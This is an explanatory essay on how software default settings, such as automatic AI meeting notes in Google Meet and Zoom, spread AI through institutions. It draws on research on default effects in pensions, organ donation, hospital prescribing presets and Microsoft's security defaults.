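# Default settings and the spread of AI through institutions

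## What is a default setting, and who sets one for an institution's AI?

A default setting is the setting that applies when the person entitled to choose does nothing. Office software has always come with defaults for fonts, page margins and who may open a shared file. Some defaults now determine whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system is used in an institution's work.

One evening in October 2026, the clerk of a hypothetical small town council opens a committee meeting with four councillors on Google Meet, Google's video-call service. Gemini, Google's AI model, starts taking notes, and the clerk is later emailed a link to a written summary. No councillor voted for this, the clerk pressed no button, and the contractor who looks after the council's computers has not opened the settings page since spring. In January 2026, Google (2026) gave users a switch that would start notes automatically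 in any meeting they hosted, and left it off by default. In July, Google (2026) announced another option, automatic notes for meetings of three or more people, which it turned on for customers of its Business Standard and Business Plus plans and off for customers of its Enterprise plans. Users would notice no change before 21 September, and administrators could change the setting before then. Digital Matters' *Gemini Defaults in Google Workspace* (2026), a checklist for administrators, gives 29 September as the day the notes would begin. Two councils on different plans could therefore both leave their settings unchanged all summer, and by October only one of them would have AI-written notes of its meetings.

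### Defaults, mandates and recommendations

An opt-in feature stays off until someone switches it on, and an opt-out feature stays on until someone switches it off. Automatic notes in Meet were opt-in at the start of the year and became opt-out for Business customers in the autumn.

Under active choice, there is no default, and a person must choose before continuing. Active choice is rarer than it looks. For a group of features that draw on people's email and documents, Google lets administrators decline to set a default and leave the decision to each user. This is active choice only if users must answer before they can continue. If they can keep working without answering, the features must be either on or off in the meantime, and that state is the default, even if it is labeled differently on the settings page.

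A mandate removes the choice. In September 2024 an AI transcription tool called Otter.ai recorded a meeting at an Ontario hospital where physicians were discussing seven patients. The hospital, which had never approved the tool, responded with a firewall that blocked it and similar tools for everyone on site, whatever they preferred. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, in a letter to the hospital titled *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), also recommended an enforced "lobby" for any virtual meeting about patients' health information, with the host approving each participant by hand. The host would have no say over whether to have a lobby but would face an active choice about each person in it, since nobody gets in until the host decides.

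A recommendation does not change a setting or who gets to choose it. The State of Indiana's *Live Streaming and Records Management* guidance advises state and local bodies to use an AI note-taking bot only if the office itself turned the bot on and will review the notes for accuracy. The B Square's *Live-streamed govt meetings now required by Indiana law*, a local news report, quotes an earlier wording that also told offices to remove any such bot that joined a meeting. If a clerk agrees with this guidance but changes nothing, the software will keep working as it did before.

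Recommendations can propose a default, sometimes unclearly. The State of Indiana's *AI Transcription & Recording Best Practices* (2026) asks meeting hosts to treat unanimous consent as the standard before they record, but also asks them not to record if a participant would like to opt out. These rules differ when a participant stays silent, which prevents the recording under the first rule but allows it under the second.

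### From the vendor to the single case

The vendor chooses a setting's initial value, which can differ between customers. Google's default for automatic notes depends on the customer's plan. The features that draw on email and documents are off by default for organisations based in the European Economic Area, Japan, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, and on everywhere else.

The administrator comes next, and controls the settings for all users in a tenant, which is one organisation's separate account within a cloud software service. Administrators can usually choose different settings for different parts of an organisation. Google's *Choose automatic meeting artifact settings for your organization* explains that a department inherits the setting from the level above unless the administrator overrides it, and that a setting for a specially defined group takes precedence over the department's.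 Our council's contractor could switch notes off for the staff who handle personnel matters and leave them on for the parks committee. According to the same instructions, turning automatic notes on affects only new meetings, so a monthly meeting already in the calendar keeps its old setting.

Administrators use this power differently, even with the same product. Stanford University keeps the AI features of Zoom, another video-call service, off by default but lets people switch them on. The New School, a university in New York, enables Zoom's AI meeting summaries by default but tells hosts to leave the option to start them automatically unticked. A newcomer to either university would probably assume that Zoom works that way everywhere.

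Managers sit between the administrator and the individual, but software often has no settings at their level. Some products have them. Meetric's *Notetaker Join Settings, Bot Join & Recording Logic & Meeting Ownership* describes a note-taking bot with separate settings for the account, the department, the team and the user. A more specific setting overrides a broader one if the administrator allows overrides at that level. Where a product lacks these settings, a manager can still set a rule, but how closely the team follows it depends on the manager's standing with them.

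Individual users choose for their own work. In Google Meet, for example, they can override the administrator's default for automatic notes. The official handling a particular case chooses last. In a meeting this is the host, and in a benefits office it would be the caseworker handling a claim. According to Zoom's *Administrative Controls*, a host can switch off the summary during the meeting and delete it if it started in error, while participants can only ask the host to do so. The University of Southern California (USC) warns its staff that once they have selected automatic start in Zoom, the summary begins as soon as anyone opens their meeting, even if they are absent.

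A choice at any of these points, or a failure to choose, becomes the default for the people further down. If the council's contractor never opens the settings page, Google's setting passes to the clerk, who sees the same screen as if the contractor had deliberately chosen it. Google's user instructions, *Calendar & Meet settings for "take notes for me"*, explain that notes may start automatically "based on your Admin's setting", but in a Business tenant whose administrator has never changed it, that setting is the one Google chose.

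Some products let an administrator lock a setting. In Zoom, an administrator can lock certain features for the whole account or for a group, so that users cannot change them. Google offers a similar control over who receives the notes from a meeting. By default they go to invited guests inside the organisation, and hosts can widen or narrow that. If the administrator withdraws the hosts' permission to change the setting, the value the administrator selected "will be enforced" (Google, 2026). The administrator still has a default, because Google's initial value applies until the administrator picks another, but the hosts now have a mandate. Whether a setting counts as a default therefore depends on whose choice is in question. Locks work equally well for keeping AI on and for keeping it off.

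An institution's own settings cover only its own tenant. Separate note-taking bots join meetings as participants, on the instructions of whoever installed them. Coworker's *Configuring network level notetaker settings* describes one that by default joins every calendar meeting of its customers' users, including meetings with people from other organisations. The Ontario recording happened in a similar way. A physician had left the hospital in June 2023, but the organiser of a meeting group never removed the physician's personal email address from the invitation. More than a year later, the physician installed Otter.ai on a personal device. Scassa's *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* explains that the tool can scan a user's calendar, join the scheduled meetings and send out the results without further action by the user. It found the old invitation and joined.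 Nobody at the hospital had turned it on, and no setting in the hospital's own AI tools would have kept it out.

TechTarget's trade-press article *What businesses really need from an AI off switch* points out that a later software update can reverse an administrator's setting, and that hiding an AI assistant from users does not necessarily stop the system behind it from processing their data. Aelin Golsarry, a consultant interviewed for the article, thinks customers who ask how to turn AI off have skipped an earlier question: "Who had the authority to turn it on?" A contract can settle that authority more durably than a settings page, because a vendor that renames or removes a switch still owes the customer whatever it promised in writing.

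### Access, operating and decision defaults

Defaults for AI differ in how much happens when nobody acts. An access default makes an AI feature available, but a user must still choose to use it. At The New School, for example, every host's account has the summary feature, but no summary appears until a host starts one.

An operating default goes further than an access default because the feature runs without a user asking. The notes that start automatically in the council's meeting are a typical example. A busy clerk who ignores the feature produces no AI output under an access default, but still produces a document after every meeting under an operating default.

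With a decision default, an AI's output takes effect unless a person changes it. Gmail's automatic sorting of email is a mild example. The software files a message under "Promotions", and it stays there unless the reader moves it. If the message was an invoice, the reader may pay late without having made any decision about it.

Software settings usually govern access and operation, while decision defaults are often set in an institution's procedures. Suppose the council adopts a rule that the AI's notes become the official minutes unless a member objects within five days. A mistaken record of a vote will then stand if no one objects in time. The earlier Indiana wording instead calls for an office to review the notes and convert them into official minutes, so the AI's text has no official standing until a person has done that work. Google's settings page would look the same under either rule.

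### Access, use, reliance and control

An AI tool isn't necessarily running an institution just because people there have it, though people often argue as if it were. The range from having a tool to the tool running things includes four separate conditions.

| Condition | Meaning | In the council |
|---|---|---|
| Access | An AI feature is available to people | The council's plan includes note-taking |
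| Use | People actually work with the feature | The clerk opens and reads the notes |
| Reliance | AI output shapes a decision or a piece of work | The clerk writes the minutes from the notes |
| Control | People can see what the AI does, correct it and stop it, and could do the task without it | The clerk can catch a wrong vote count, switch the notes off and take minutes by hand |

*Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates an organisation's choice to buy and deploy an AI tool from an individual's voluntary and consistent use of it. It separates both from reliance, which it defines as the rate at which people replace their initial judgement with the AI's recommendation. The paper assumes that people choose to adopt a tool before they rely on it, which may not hold for operating defaults. The council's clerk never chose the note-taker but may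 still copy from its notes because they are there. The clerk may also have stopped taking notes, and so have no initial judgement to replace. The broader meaning of reliance in the table covers such cases.

Evidence for one condition does not establish the next. A count of licences shows how many people could use a feature, but some of them may never have opened it. Counts of activity are little better under an operating default, because forty sets of notes from forty meetings may mean only that the software ran forty times. Even if a record shows that the clerk opened every file, the notes may not have affected the minutes. To show reliance, someone would have to compare the clerk's work with and without the notes. To show over-reliance, which is reliance on wrong output, they would also need to know what was said in the meeting.

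Relying on AI also doesn't have to mean losing control. People rely heavily on accountants and interpreters but still run their own affairs, because they can question the work and go elsewhere. A council could draft all its minutes from AI notes and keep full control, as long as someone checks them and the council keeps its human fallback, meaning the staff, skills and procedures to do the job without AI. Another council might use AI for a single task, such as ranking applicants for housing, and have nobody left who can tell whether the ranking is sound. A survey would find far more AI use at the first council, even though the second has lost more control.

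Humans would lose control of an institution if they were in that second council's position across most of its work. Its elected or appointed heads would keep their titles, but they could no longer find out how its decisions are made, change them, or keep the institution running without the AI. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that this could happen step by step as AI replaces human participation, without any sudden takeover.

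## How strong are default effects, and do they last?

Researchers have measured default effects for more than twenty years, mostly outside software, especially in pensions and organ donation. Defaults can change behaviour greatly, but the size of the effect varies widely, and one that looks very large in the first few months can turn out to be small over a working life.

### Automatic enrolment in pensions

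Many US employers offer a 401(k), a retirement savings plan that employees pay into from their wages, often with a matching contribution from the employer. Traditionally, employees had to sign up. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied a large US company that began enrolling new employees automatically, so anyone who did not want to save had to opt out. They had noted in an earlier version of the paper (Madrian and Shea, 2000) that the plan's economic features stayed the same, so better terms cannot explain the study's results.

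With automatic enrollment, participation in the retirement plan rose from 37% to 86% among employees with three to fifteen months at the company, according to *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2024), a review that Madrian co-wrote. Nearly two-thirds of the automatically enrolled employees had kept both the contribution rate and the investments that the company picked for them. Few of the employees hired before automatic enrollment had chosen that combination.

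Comparing people hired before and after a change can mislead if the two groups differ in other ways, but results from other large employers make that an unlikely explanation here. Automatic enrolment raised participation at those employers by 50 to 67 percentage points after six months of employment, and by 31 to 34 points after three years. Removing a financial incentive had a smaller effect. When an employer with automatic enrolment stopped matching its employees' contributions, participation fell by only 8 points.

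The default also affected how much people saved. One company enrolled new employees at 3% of pay and later raised the default to 6%. Under the higher default, the share of employees contributing 6% rose from 24% to 49%, and the share contributing 3% fell from 28% to 4%. Employees had the same financial reason to choose 6% in both periods, because it was the lowest rate that earned the full employer match.

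### Organ donation

*Do Defaults Save Lives?* (Johnson and Goldstein, 2003) reports an online experiment and a comparison of countries. People often cite the two studies together, but they support different conclusions.

In the experiment, participants imagined that they had moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be organ donors there. Of those who would be donors only if they opted in, 42% agreed to donate, compared with 82% of those who would be donors unless they opted out and 79% of those who had no default and had to choose. Most of the gap between the two defaults therefore came from the opt-in form, which left out many people who would have agreed if they had been made to choose.

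The differences between countries are larger but harder to attribute to defaults. Consent rates ran from 4.25% to 27.5% in four European countries with opt-in rules, and from 85.9% to 99.98% in seven with opt-out rules. These countries differ in many ways besides their defaults. Opt-out countries also count everyone who has never objected as consenting, including people who have never thought about it, so a consent rate of 99.98% is mostly a count of people who did nothing.

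A higher consent rate does not guarantee more transplants. Johnson and Goldstein (2004), in *Defaults and Donation Decisions*, also compared actual donations and found a statistically significant advantage for countries that presume consent. (The abstract says "opt-in countries" had the advantage, but this must be a slip, since it also says they had much higher rates of apparent agreement.) A later review, *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), describes presumed consent as one of many factors that determine how many organs people donate and how many lives this saves. It urges governments to invest in the medical infrastructure for recovering and transplanting organs as well. White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, cite a 2018 policy study by Parsons in which switching to a donation default did not increase donation.

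Kessler and Roth (2025) cite data from New England's donor service for 2010 to 2012, when hospitals' rate of organ recovery from medically suitable potential donors was 32 to 44 percentage points higher if the person had registered. Registering everybody by default should not be expected to produce the same gain, because the people on an American register chose to join it. They probably differ from those who did not, and their choice to register is evidence of their wishes in a way that silence under an opt-out law is not.

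On this evidence, opt-out registration reliably changes who counts as a donor. It may also raise the number of organs transplanted, but by much less than it raises consent rates, and not everywhere.

### Why people stay with a default

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) uses a framework from Dinner and colleagues (2011) that offers three explanations for default effects: ease, endorsement and endowment.

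Ease means that keeping the default takes less effort than changing it, though the difference can be tiny or considerable. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarised statement.

Endorsement means people take the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. Madrian and Shea thought that some employees treated the company's default investments as investment advice.

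Endowment means that people treat the preselected option as something they already have. They judge any alternative by what they would gain and lose by switching, and because losses tend to weigh more than gains, the default has an advantage. In one experiment, Moshinsky and Bar-Hillel (2010) made a policy more attractive by arbitrarily labelling it the status quo.

The effort of switching, the advice a default seems to imply, and the sense of already owning it could each explain why more people end up with the default. A simple comparison of opt-in and opt-out cannot separate these effects, so researchers have to vary each factor independently.

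One large employer required each new employee to state a pension contribution rate by a deadline, and later replaced this active choice with ordinary opt-in enrolment. Under active choice the employer had preselected nothing, so employees had no default to take as advice or to feel they owned. Participation in the third month was 28 percentage points higher under active choice than under opt-in, and participation under opt-in took two and a half years to reach the same level.

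This pattern suggests that employees meant to join and kept putting it off. If they had taken non-enrolment as the company's advice, they would have had little reason to join a year later. A 2001 survey at another large employer found the same gap between intention and action: 68% of employees thought they were saving too little, 24% planned to save more soon, and only 3% did.

The same research group also made signing up easier while leaving the default the same, so employees who did nothing still stayed out. Under Quick Enrollment, employees could tick one box to join at a preselected contribution rate with preselected investments. At two large employers, this raised participation among employees not yet in the plan by 10 to 20 percentage points within three months. It worked equally well whether the preselected rate was 2%, 3% or 4%. Complexity had evidently been keeping some people out.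 But employees may also have taken the preselected options as a recommendation, so the test does not fully isolate the effect of reducing effort.

Effort cannot be the whole explanation, because Johnson and Goldstein found their 40-point gap in an online questionnaire, where changing an answer takes almost no effort. Other researchers have tested the explanations more directly by timing people's responses to measure ease, asking them to report their thoughts to measure endowment, or asking what they think of the person who set the default to measure endorsement. Tannenbaum and colleagues (2017) found that defaults had less effect on people who did not trust whoever had set them.

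Few studies include such measures, so Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders read the design of each default study and rate how likely each explanation was to play a role. Designs that scored higher for endorsement or endowment had larger effects, but scores for ease did not predict the size of the effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues urge caution because the ratings are rough and the studies seldom varied the effort of opting out. Effort may still matter, particularly given the evidence of delay in pensions.

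### The average effect and how much it varies

Those ratings come from a meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, which pooled 58 sets of results from comparisons of opt-out and opt-in defaults for the same choice, covering 73,675 people. The average effect was d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83).

The number d, or Cohen's d, expresses a difference between two groups in standard deviations:

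d = (average under opt-out − average under opt-in) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much people within a group differ from one another. If donations followed a bell curve, a d of 0.68 would mean that the average person under opt-out gave more than about 75% of people under opt-in did. For yes-or-no choices, the average difference was 27 percentage points. Columbia Business School, where some of the researchers worked, summarised this as people choosing the preselected option "27 percent more often", which is a different claim. If 40% of people choose something under opt-in, a rise of 27 points brings the share to 67%, while a rise of 27 percent brings it to only 51%.

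The famous studies found larger effects than this average, so anyone who knows only those studies will overestimate the effect of a typical default. Under the conversion that Jachimowicz and colleagues used for yes-or-no choices, the online organ-donation experiment has a d of about 0.86, and the increase in pension participation from 37% to 86% has a d of about 1.07.

The effects also vary widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and two were significantly negative, meaning that fewer people took an option when it was the default. White and colleagues describe such a reversal among parents deciding whether to vaccinate their sons against human papillomavirus, a sexually transmitted virus. When parents had to opt in, 75% accepted the vaccine, compared with 52% when they had to opt out. More recently, *Framing the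 Default*, an experiment on choices about changing jobs and taking medication, found a "weak to non-existent" default effect.

Sampling error explains only about 2% of the variation that Jachimowicz and colleagues found across studies. Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases and smaller effects on environmental choices, but most of the variation remained after the researchers accounted for the subject of the choice, the study setting and the three explanations. An organisation that introduces a new default therefore has little basis for predicting an effect close to 0.68.

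### Publication bias

The average could also be too high, because researchers and journals tend to publish studies that find an effect, and a meta-analysis can miss the ones that don't. Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for this bias and found little sign of it. They estimated that eight studies were missing, but these had large effects, and including them raised the average to 0.80. They warned that such tests are less reliable when results vary as much as these do.

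*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) pooled more than 200 studies of nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave people free to choose as they like. Defaults are one type of nudge. The first published version gave an average effect size (d) of 0.62 for defaults and 0.45 for all nudges. A later correction changed the figure for all nudges to 0.43. Mertens and colleagues saw signs of moderate publication bias but kept their general conclusion that nudges work.

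Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, thought the bias was severe. They reanalysed the data by combining many statistical models, each with its own assumptions about which results get published, and giving most weight to those that predicted the data best. The average effect across all nudges fell from 0.43 to 0.04.

The reply by Maier and colleagues has no separate figure for defaults. It groups them under "structure", along with changes to the range of options or their consequences. The correction reduced the average effect for this group from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43, and the evidence was almost evenly balanced between some average effect and none. When they used only the most precise estimate from each study, the average was 0.23 and the evidence favoured an effect by about three to one. For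 nudges that only supply information, there was strong evidence against any average effect. The correction therefore leaves the size of a typical default effect very uncertain, but doesn't show that defaults fail.

Some critics reject averaging the effects of different nudges altogether. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, point out that the largest effect in the food studies, with a d of 3.08, came from a "nudge" that consisted of serving people bigger portions of pasta, which led them to eat more. An average that combines this with text-message reminders is not a useful estimate of the effect of either. They also suggest that published studies could understate the effect of defaults rather than overstate it, because researchers may not bother to study a default that they already know will have a large effect.

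In their *Rejoinder* on Bayesian Spectacles, Maier and colleagues wrote that they would now call their paper "No Overall Evidence", since some nudges may well work. They still thought readers should lower their expectations, because only 21.5% of the effects exceeded a d of 0.3 after correction.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) attributes the near-zero average to an assumption that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. Since few published effects are negative, this assumption implies that many negative results went unpublished. But the published results would look the same if most nudges did a little good and a few did a lot, so they cannot show which is true. Replication Index also calculates that the positive effects in the corrected models still average between 0.26 and 0.44. This argument is weaker, because the positive half of any bell curve centred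 on zero averages above zero.

The best-known evidence on nudges from outside academic journals excludes those that change a default. DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared published nudge studies with trials by government "nudge units" and found smaller effects in the government trials. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) attributed 60% to 70% of the difference to publication bias. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) covered efforts to change behaviour of every kind, from incentives to nudges, and found that the average effect dropped from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction for publication bias.

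The figure of 0.68 probably overstates the effect a new default would have, though no one has established by how much. The pension results are more reliable because they come from the payroll and plan records of several large employers, and selective publication is unlikely to explain 50-point shifts that recur across firms.

### From the first year to a working life

Pensions also provide the best evidence on whether default effects last. There were early doubts about whether automatic enrolment increased savings as well as participation. *For Better or For Worse* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2001) found that more people joined, but many stayed at low default contribution rates and in cautious default investments. On average, these effects on savings roughly cancelled out, although the people who would have saved least saved more.

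Choi and colleagues (2024) followed employees at nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. To compare employees on one scale, they calculated the constant share of pay that would have produced the retirement savings each person kept. At the four firms that introduced only automatic enrolment, the estimated effect shrank as they took more of the employees' later lives into account. Beshears and colleagues report the estimate at each step.

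| What the estimate takes into account | Extra saving, as % of pay |
|---|---|
| First year at the firm, projected forward | 2.2 |
| First five years at the firm | 1.8 |
| Employer contributions that leavers forfeit | 1.5 |
| Cash that leavers withdraw | 0.6 |

For someone earning $40,000 a year, the estimate falls from $880 a year to $240.

Default effects shrink partly because other people catch up. Employees who have to sign up themselves often do so eventually, or raise their contributions faster than those who started on the default. At a firm with a 5% default contribution, the gap in total contributions between automatically enrolled employees and those who had to sign up fell from 2.3% of pay at the opt-out deadline to 0.6% by the end of the first year, even though more of the automatically enrolled employees were still taking part. Some of them had apparently stayed at 5% when they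 would otherwise have chosen to save more.

The next reduction comes from rules at many firms that let employees keep the employer's contributions only after a certain time in the job. At four of the nine firms, anyone who left within three years lost all of them. People change jobs often enough for this to matter. Between 43% and 90% of the employees at each firm had left within five years.

Withdrawals account for the largest reduction. Employees who left a firm took out 42% of the money in their accounts as cash instead of keeping it in a retirement plan. The share was close to 100% for accounts under $1,000 and about 35% for those between $10,000 and $20,000. Automatic enrolment creates many small accounts because it brings in people who save little and may soon leave. A second default could then remove these employees from the plan when they left. During the study period, an employer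 could close an account of under $1,000 and send the owner a cheque unless the owner gave other instructions.

The figure of 0.6% comes from only four firms, and the calculation assumes that people behave the same way at each later job. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a larger sample could give a quite different number. But other data also suggest a smaller effect. Alight, which keeps records for pension plans, reported that 40% of departing workers among its more than two million participants cashed out their whole account. Withdrawing the money may be sensible for someone between jobs, so a smaller pension effect does not necessarily leave people worse off.

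Some of the extra saving may also come from borrowing. When the UK made automatic enrolment compulsory, it randomly assigned starting dates to small employers, which let researchers measure the policy's effects. Each month of automatic enrolment added £32 to £38 to an employee's pension and £7 to their unsecured debt. Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) found no fall in other savings under automatic enrolment, but Choi and colleagues describe those estimates as imprecise.

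Automatic increases in contributions give more direct evidence that a default's effect can weaken. An employee's contribution rises each year, typically by 1% of pay, unless the employee objects. An influential earlier study put acceptance at about 85%, but its data mostly ended before the first increase was due, so it missed anyone who opted out at the last moment. In 21 plans where Choi and colleagues could see what happened on the day an increase was due, 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Automatic increases added only 0.2% of pay to long-run saving at the two firms that introduced them on top of automatic enrolment.

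### When a default should be strong or weak

A default should be strong when people decide in a hurry. White and colleagues tested this with small donations. In their first experiment, 122 people recruited online earned an extra ten cents. Some learned that the money would go to a children's cancer charity unless they clicked on a smiley face, and others that they would keep it unless they clicked. The researchers recorded how long each person took to decide. In later experiments they controlled the time, and gave some participants only two seconds. Across the experiments, the default increased donations when people had little time, but had little or no effect when they had longer. This held even for participants who did not know their time was limited, so a feeling of pressure cannot be the only reason.

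Two earlier experiments found that time made no difference. White and colleagues reply that nobody in those experiments was really rushed, because even the quick participants in one took about 20 seconds and nearly everyone in the other took about five minutes. But ten cents is a very small stake, and the pension studies are a counterexample, since employees had months to decide and mostly kept the default. This is probably because they didn't spend that time on the decision. Someone who never thinks about a pension has deliberated for less time than a participant given two seconds to choose.

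Defaults should have less effect on people with strong preferences. Johnson and Goldstein made this point about organ donation, and *In the Literature* (2005), a commentary in a medical ethics journal, calls it troubling that many people cannot have had firm views on donation if the wording of a form can change so many answers. Defaults work better for consumer products than for environmental choices, and Jachimowicz and colleagues speculate that this is because people have weaker preferences about products.

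People are more likely to keep a default when they trust whoever set it, and suspicion can make them more likely to reject it. Brown and Krishna (2004) found that preselecting options for products such as computers and holiday packages could put sceptical customers off those options. Staff may likewise interpret a setting differently depending on whether they think their employer or a software vendor chose it, and why.

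A default should also hold better when leaving it means giving something up. As the UK raised the minimum default pension contribution from 2% to 5% and then 8% of income, opt-outs did not rise significantly. But employees who opted out also lost an employer contribution, which grew from 1% to 3% of income over the same period. They may therefore have stayed enrolled as much for the money as out of inertia.

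Repeated reminders work against a default because each one gives people another chance to reject it. Acceptance of automatic contribution increases was about 60% in plans run by Vanguard, a large investment company, but 43% at the first increase in the plans Choi and colleagues studied. They suspect that employees in those plans were more aware of the increase dates.

A default most affects the thing it directly sets, and has less effect on outcomes that depend on further steps. At one firm that Choi and colleagues studied, automatic enrolment raised the share of employees paying into the plan by 72 percentage points in their first month of eligibility. Total contributions rose by only 1.6% of pay, because the default contribution rate was 2%.

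## Do organisations keep the defaults their software arrives with?

The evidence on pensions and organ donation comes from people who decided for themselves. In an organisation, whoever can change a software setting usually decides for everyone else, and may need approval from a lawyer or a committee first. One decision can affect thousands of people, so the average effects that researchers found in individuals do not apply directly to organisations.

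### Why an organisation might keep a default or change it

Some default settings stay in place because nobody is responsible for them. In our town council, the clerk and the contractor could each reasonably assume that somebody else had decided to have AI notes. Other organisations have nobody to ask about their settings. Weinert (2022), then Microsoft's director of identity security, wrote in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* that many companies lack security experts and often have no IT team at all.

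Fear of blame may also lead people to keep the default. If the contractor switches the notes off and two councillors later disagree about a vote, the contractor will have to explain the change, whereas if a confidential remark leaks because the notes were left on, the contractor can say the product came that way. This is a plausible argument about incentives, but it is not a measured effect.

Business software can have hundreds of settings, and updates add more. Administrators with limited time will sensibly start with the settings that have caused trouble, so one that nobody complains about may never be reviewed. Individuals keep defaults partly because changing them takes effort and partly because they treat them as recommendations. The same could be true of administrators, since many will assume that the vendor knows its own product.

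Other features of organisations make them more likely to change defaults. A large employer may put new software through procurement and privacy reviews, where specialists are paid to question the vendor's choices. A hospital also has legal duties to protect patients' information, and a regulator is unlikely to accept the excuse that a setting was already on. An hour spent on a setting is also easier to justify when it affects 10,000 employees than when it affects only one's own pension.

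These checks mostly happen when an organisation buys software, so they are less likely to catch a setting that the vendor adds or changes later. Vendors' defaults are therefore likely to last longest in small organisations without specialist staff, and when they are introduced after the purchase.

### Presets in hospital ordering systems

When a doctor orders a drug in an electronic health record, the form may already contain a quantity, which the doctor can change. The hospital's IT department controls this preset, so studies of such presets mainly show how professionals respond to a default their own institution chose.

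*Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* (Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial that randomly divided the 32 primary care sites and four emergency departments of Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx, New York, into two groups. In one group, new prescriptions for opioid painkillers started at 10 tablets. The other group kept the existing presets, which were typically 30 tablets or blank. The trial covered 490 prescribers and 21,331 patients, from six months before the change to 18 months after it.

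At the sites with the new preset, the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose from 38.3% to 54.1%. It also rose at the other sites, from 28.4% to 36.0%, because doctors were already becoming more cautious with opioids. After adjusting for differences between the sites, doctors and patients, Bachhuber and colleagues attributed 7.6 percentage points to the preset (95% confidence interval 6.1 to 9.2). A simple before-and-after comparison would have given an effect of 15.8 points, about twice as large.

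The effect on the average prescription is less certain because the estimate depends heavily on the statistical model. The adjusted estimate is a reduction of 2.1 tablets, but the raw average fell less at the sites with the new preset (6.9 tablets) than at the others (10.4 tablets), which had started higher.

The preset's effect on the share of small prescriptions did not fade during the trial, and was 2 points larger after the first six months than during them. The preset did not significantly increase how often patients overall came back for more opioids or care. In an exploratory analysis, though, it raised repeat orders by 4.8 points more for the most tightly controlled opioids, such as oxycodone, than for the others. Ten tablets were probably too few for some of those patients. Doctors at the sites with the preset still wrote 46% of prescriptions for more than 10 tablets.

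A preset for statins, which lower cholesterol, had a larger effect. In *Change in Default Prescription Length and Statin Prescribing Behavior*, the share of statin prescriptions written for 90 days rose from 70.7% to 91.7% after 90 days became the default. The adjusted increase was 20.3 percentage points relative to levothyroxine, a thyroid drug used for comparison. Many patients take statins for years, so doctors probably had little reason to object to the longer supply, whereas the right number of opioid tablets depends on the patient's pain. Before the change, Black and Hispanic patients and people in poorer areas were less likely to get a 90-day supply. Most of these gaps closed afterwards, but the gap between Hispanic and non-Hispanic white patients only narrowed, from 19.9 points to 6.9.

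Doctors may also welcome a preset that helps them do what they already intend. Clinicians at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England wanted to use less starch, a fluid given through a drip. In April 2009 the hospital removed it from a prescribing template but left it available elsewhere in the system. Herbert, Bordeaux and colleagues found in *Use of defaults on an electronic prescribing tool* (2013) that average use fell from 480 ml per patient to 21 ml. They had no comparison group and only about five months of data from before the change, but a gradual trend is unlikely to explain a 96% fall.

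The longest follow-up has a similar weakness. *The persistent benefits of decreasing default pill counts for postoperative narcotic prescriptions* reports that opioid prescriptions after surgery were 35% smaller on average in the five years after a Connecticut health system lowered its preset. But the number of opioid prescriptions across the state also fell by 20% between 2017 and 2021, so the whole reduction can't be attributed to the preset.

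Some hospitals have tried removing the preset quantity for opioid prescriptions, so that clinicians must choose it themselves. Lord, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults*, compared the four months before and after one emergency department removed a preset of 20 tablets. Prescriptions became 15% smaller, though the change differed between groups of staff. Bachhuber and colleagues cite two earlier studies of removing presets, which had mixed results. Requiring a choice has also had mixed results for other orders. According to *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a systematic review, orders for cancer screening and flu vaccination increased when prompts made clinicians decide whether to place them, but statin prescribing increased only when doctors also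 learned how they compared with their peers.

The quantity presets applied to the professional. They most resemble a decision default for AI, but a mild one, because the doctor still has to decide to prescribe the drug and sign the order. Bristol's template was closer to an access default, because it determined which fluids were easy to reach.

These studies are weaker evidence about hospitals as organisations, because each took place where somebody had already decided to change a preset. They cannot show how many hospitals never reviewed theirs. Montefiore's old presets do suggest some neglect. The preset quantities for the 44 opioid products in the trial were mostly 30 or blank, with several outliers, which looks more like years of accumulation than a policy.

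### Multi-factor login in business software

Microsoft's figures on login security are more direct evidence, because the default applied to the administrator. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) asks users for proof of identity besides a password, such as approving the login on their phone. When Microsoft first offered it to all its business customers as an option, fewer than 2% of monthly active users had it, according to Miller (2025), an analyst at the research firm Directions on Microsoft.

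Doing nothing carried considerable risk. The Register (2020) reported Microsoft's estimate that attackers got into about 0.5% of business accounts every month, or 50 accounts in an organisation of 10,000 people. Weinert later wrote that more than 99.9% of hacked accounts had no multi-factor authentication (MFA). If few accounts used MFA, that percentage would be high even if MFA did nothing, but security specialists widely agreed that it worked.

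In October 2019 Microsoft began switching on "security defaults", a package that includes MFA, for every new tenant. The package was available with any licence. By May 2022 it covered more than 30 million organisations, and Weinert reported that most left it on, while others replaced it with stricter rules of their own. Microsoft gave no percentage for either group.

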